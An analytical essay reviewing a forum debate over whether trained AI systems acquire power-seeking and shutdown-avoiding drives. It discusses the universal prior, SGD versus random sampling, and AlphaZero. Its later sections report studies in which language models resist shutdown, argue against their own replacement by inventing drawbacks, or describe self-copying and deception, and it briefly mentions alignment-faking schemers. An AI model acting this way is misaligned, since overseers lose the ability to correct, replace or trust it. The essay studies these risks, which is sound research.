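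The reply to the commenter's point about chess cited Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had speculated about something similar. The reply assumed that Bostrom would predict the same of a chess program, whatever its model of the world contained.

That seems to be a misreading. Bostrom's 2012 paper discusses a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and which turns on humanity if it "expects" that doing so will yield more decimals. A program that searches only over chess moves has no expectations about humanity. The reply's better point was that instrumental convergence "wouldn't really be an interesting problem" if confining a machine to a harmless domain were always this easy.

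The Riemann hypothesis is no longer open. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

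The proof doesn't test Bostrom's example, which concerns a superintelligence whose final goal is to settle the hypothesis and which can rebuild the planet. Claude was helping a mathematician, and there is no sign that it had that final goal. Anthropic reported that, after an earlier request had produced only a partial result, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. The proof took much less than a planet's worth of computers, but this doesn't affect the example, because a machine that wanted to be as certain as possible could keep checking a finished proof, as Bostrom's other agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

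## Do trained systems acquire drives that nobody trained into them?

In the second half of the argument, zulupineapple argues that even if planners tend to seek power, a mind found by search or training will rarely have a property that nobody selected for. Whether that is true depends on how the mind is sampled. A commenter on the post pointed out that any claim about a "random program" is true under some way of sampling programs.

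zulupineapple's procedure weights programs by length and draws from those that pass a simple test. The usual weighting halves a program's chances for every extra bit of length. Suppose that 1,000 programs can run the paperclip factory and that 10 of them would go on to seize resources. If all 1,000 are equally long, the chance of drawing one of the 10 is 1%. If those 10 are each 5 bits shorter than the others, each has 32 times the weight, and the chance is 320 in 1,310, or about 24%. With a 7-bit advantage it would be 56%, and 7 bits is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter of text. If the 10 were 5 bits longer instead, the chance would fall to about 0.03%.

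So the result is very sensitive to the weighting, even within zulupineapple's own procedure. It depends on whether the dangerous programs are shorter than the harmless ones, which the post left open in its last caveat.

The commenter who raised backchaining cited Christiano's argument about consequentialists, which concerns the "universal prior". This is a mathematical rule for predicting a sequence of bits from all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight given to shorter programs. Christiano restated the argument in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Suppose a camera outputs the sequence. One program that produces it simulates our universe and reads off the bits at the camera's location, which takes a long description to specify. Another simulates a simple universe where a civilization evolves, suspects that someone elsewhere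 is using the universal prior, and writes bits in places where a short program is likely to read them. Christiano thinks those places are easier to specify than an arbitrary camera's location, so programs of the second kind would dominate the predictions.

The essay Christiano was answering denies this, arguing that people inside a simulated universe can't see the program's output and so can't know which of their actions would affect it. Christiano replied that they could make good guesses and try many places at once.

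Whoever is right, the argument has little bearing on a search for a factory program. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so a program can simulate billions of years of history before it outputs anything. No engineer could run or test such a program. The simpler point, that a planner may be shorter than a long list of responses, doesn't depend on this argument.

### Is training like a random draw?

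Engineers usually train an AI system by starting with a neural network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random, and adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce its errors. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. This differs from drawing programs at random and discarding the failures, but zulupineapple thought the difference was unimportant and compared training to picking a random point on a world map and then finding the nearest point 2 km above sea level. The outcome is still random in an important sense, and zulupineapple expected it to be "close" to the result of drawing random points until one was high enough.

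The two methods can give very different results on the map. Drawing random points until one is high enough would often return Antarctica or Tibet and almost never Hawaii, whose volcanoes are a tiny fraction of the world's high ground. Going from a random point to the nearest high ground would return Hawaii quite often, because its volcanoes are the closest high ground to a huge stretch of the Pacific. Similarly, a kind of mind that is very rare among those that pass a test could still be a common result of training.

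Whether this happens with neural networks is an empirical question. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on small tasks with two possible answers, including image classification. Networks that all fit the training data can still label new examples differently, so the researchers counted how often each labeling of a set of test examples came up. They compared these counts with an estimate of how often the same labeling would come up among random networks that happened to fit the training data. The two agreed closely, and both were weighted heavily toward simple patterns. But the estimate used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and details such as the choice of training algorithm made some difference.

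Later work is more mixed. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) generated random networks and kept those that made no errors on the training data, which is very close to zulupineapple's procedure. These networks did worse on new examples than networks trained with SGD. The experiments used at most 32 training examples because random networks so rarely get every example right. A program that guessed between two answers would get all 32 right only about once in 4 billion attempts.

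Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the amount of data may explain the conflict. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how well random networks would do, without waiting for lucky draws. The networks were small image classifiers, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. The advantage of gradient training over random drawing generally shrank as the amount of data grew.

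Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training real networks is probably not an exact draw of this kind. They endorse a looser version, in which training is more likely to end in a large region of similar solutions than in a small one. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, likewise find that the late stages of SGD resemble a random draw, but one limited by which solutions SGD can reach from its current point.

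These experiments measured accuracy and complexity, and none tested for drives. They support the comparison between training and random drawing more strongly than the map does. But the draw they describe heavily favors simple solutions, so the caveat about the smallest minds matters more. If a general planner is simpler than a collection of special-purpose habits, the evidence that training resembles a random draw counts against the post.

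zulupineapple's method also resembles one that some people use to argue for the opposite conclusion. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks the argument that AI systems will probably turn out to be schemers, which pretend to share human aims while planning to gain power, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The post counts idle minds instead of schemers, but the same objection applies. The number of possible minds of some kind doesn't tell us how often training would find one.

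### Doing X and having a goal to do X

The commenter habryka agreed that a randomly picked program wouldn't be subject to instrumental convergence, but argued that random programs were the wrong thing to discuss because people choose AI programs to achieve things. Existing designs also use reward functions or something similar. habryka thought a program chosen for a purpose was much more likely to be subject to instrumental convergence.

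zulupineapple replied that there is a difference between "an AI that does X" and one that "has a goal to do X", and suspected habryka of confusing the goals of an AI's makers with those of the AI. Consider two delivery robots that both bring parcels to the right door. One follows learned habits, such as turning left at the post office. The other predicts where each route leads and picks one that ends at the door. Their makers wanted the same thing from both, and a test on ordinary days wouldn't tell them apart. If roadworks close the street, the first robot gets stuck and the second finds another way. If someone reaches for the off switch, only the second could work out that the parcel will now be late.

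The distinction is sound, and it applies to neural networks in particular. As zulupineapple pointed out, engineers use a cost function to build a network, but the finished network doesn't contain that function. Another commenter objected that the network and the process that built it could still be misaligned together. zulupineapple agreed that "stupid training rewards will result in stupid programs" but said this was a different problem, since a program can do the wrong thing without seeking power or survival.

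But the distinction doesn't settle how often training produces each kind of robot. If the test includes enough closed streets, the habit-following robot will fail it. zulupineapple conceded that programs that do X are more dangerous on average than programs in general, but maintained that the dangerous fraction is "still pretty small". Nobody in the thread estimated that fraction.

### What training rewards

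The post's best example of a trained system is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. A commenter had said that neither its predecessor AlphaGo Zero nor the human species came from anything like a uniform random search. The commenter thought the most general ways of searching well use the same things that instrumental convergence predicts, such as stored resources. zulupineapple still counted AlphaZero as a random program, drawn from those that are good at Go. If a random change during training made it try to get more computing power, the attempt wouldn't help it win simulated games, so the changed version would probably lose to the original, and training would discard it.

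This argument works well for AlphaZero. No move in Go adds computing power, so a drive to acquire it could only be a distraction. The argument is weaker for an AI agent that learns by doing software tasks on a real computer. Such an agent may finish more tasks if it starts extra processes or finds an unused server, and training would then reinforce the habit. The argument shows that training won't favor a drive that has no benefit during training, which is a narrower claim than the post's.

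The commenter then restated zulupineapple's position more clearly, as the claim that convergence may guide how an agent is built without appearing in the agent itself. The commenter thought this was "not true in general" but said that defending that view would take more words.

zulupineapple admitted that humans are a harder case, because evolution does reward survival. But zulupineapple noticed that people seem to value survival for its own sake, while instrumental convergence predicts that they value it as a means to other things. People also run from tigers but often neglect remote or unlikely dangers, presumably because evolution did little to make them care. zulupineapple suspected that concern about such dangers doesn't rise much with IQ, as it should if people were reasoning their way to it. This argument is partly persuasive, but people also buy smoke detectors and life insurance,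 which are hard to explain as reflexes.

Two other commenters drew opposite lessons from evolution. One argued that human motivation gets most of its strength from evolved desires and little from intelligence, so AI systems, which did not evolve, would be even more weakly motivated than people. The other expected that if many highly capable AI systems existed at once, selection would favor those that wanted to stay alive. Both could be right, since the first was describing a newly designed system and the second a population that had been competing for some time.

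zulupineapple also made a prediction that people can test. If being turned off costs an agent points in training, then training "will certainly build an agent that resists being turned off". If training never includes that situation, the agent is unlikely to resist. A commenter replied that nobody can guarantee its absence. zulupineapple thought it "a little silly" to worry about an agent learning to resist by accident, when agents so often fail to learn what their makers intend. Even an agent trained to resist shutdown might do so only in the exact situation it had practiced.

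That reply assumes that learning stays narrow. An agent that has practiced thousands of tasks may have learned to get around locked files, crashed servers and missing permissions. A shutdown notice would be new to it, but being shut down, like those other obstacles, would keep it from finishing its task. If the agent has learned a general habit of removing obstacles, it could resist shutdown even though no training example involved a shutdown.

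### Evidence from language models

Language models complicate the prediction because they are first trained on human writing, which is full of people who fight to stay alive or keep their jobs, and of fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. The situation that zulupineapple wanted to leave out of training is therefore present from the start, even if no engineer rewards a model for surviving. A model that argues against its own shutdown might have inferred that it needs to keep running, or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story.

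These explanations are hard to separate by experiment. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some AI agents resisted being shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that conflicting instructions could explain the behavior even if the agents had no goal of surviving.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried not to rely on what models say about their own motives. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. They gave each model every scenario twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. They then counted how often the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second, even though the scores were the same both times.

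Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own role in another 25% of cases, and the tested models did that extremely rarely. When a model compared the two systems as an outsider, its verdicts tended to match those it gave as the successor. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from the answers models gave as the system facing replacement, when they invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed in the other role.

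Does this show that the models were calculating how to survive? More reasoning should then have made the bias stronger, or at least not weaker. In the three models where the researchers varied the amount of reasoning, it fell sharply:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |

The scenarios also gave the models no long-term project that survival would serve. Imitation explains both facts better than calculation does. A model told it is the current system argues like an employee defending a job, and with more time it gives the scores more attention.

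Migliarini and colleagues, however, see one of their results as a sign of "a robust optimization objective". When they told the version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% but not to zero. They also warn that models that reason at length may realize they are being tested and answer accordingly. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation cut its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgment, either. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced, even by systems with lower benchmark scores.

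The other study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), addresses more directly what training adds. It tested saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B, from successive stages of training. The first version had been trained to imitate example answers, and the next to prefer better answers over worse ones. The rest came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Each version responded to the same 76 tasks, which covered evading shutdown, self-copying, hacking, deception and similar conduct. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed convergent behavior.

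| Stage of training | Responses judged convergent |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average but on only 55% at the peak, barely better than chance. The fall by the end is more reliable, because the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses and the rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% at the end.

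The AlphaZero argument would predict this decline. A checker that rewards correct mathematics gives a model no reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, and Alparslan and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation. The starting point is harder to reconcile with the post, because a quarter of the responses already showed convergent behavior that, as far as the study shows, nobody had set out to train. However, some of the tasks come close to requesting such behavior. One puts the model in charge of organizing a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and asks whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to dealing with them. The study also scored only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether a model that describes a devious plan when invited to would carry it out, or whether a model that has stopped describing such plans could still make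 them.
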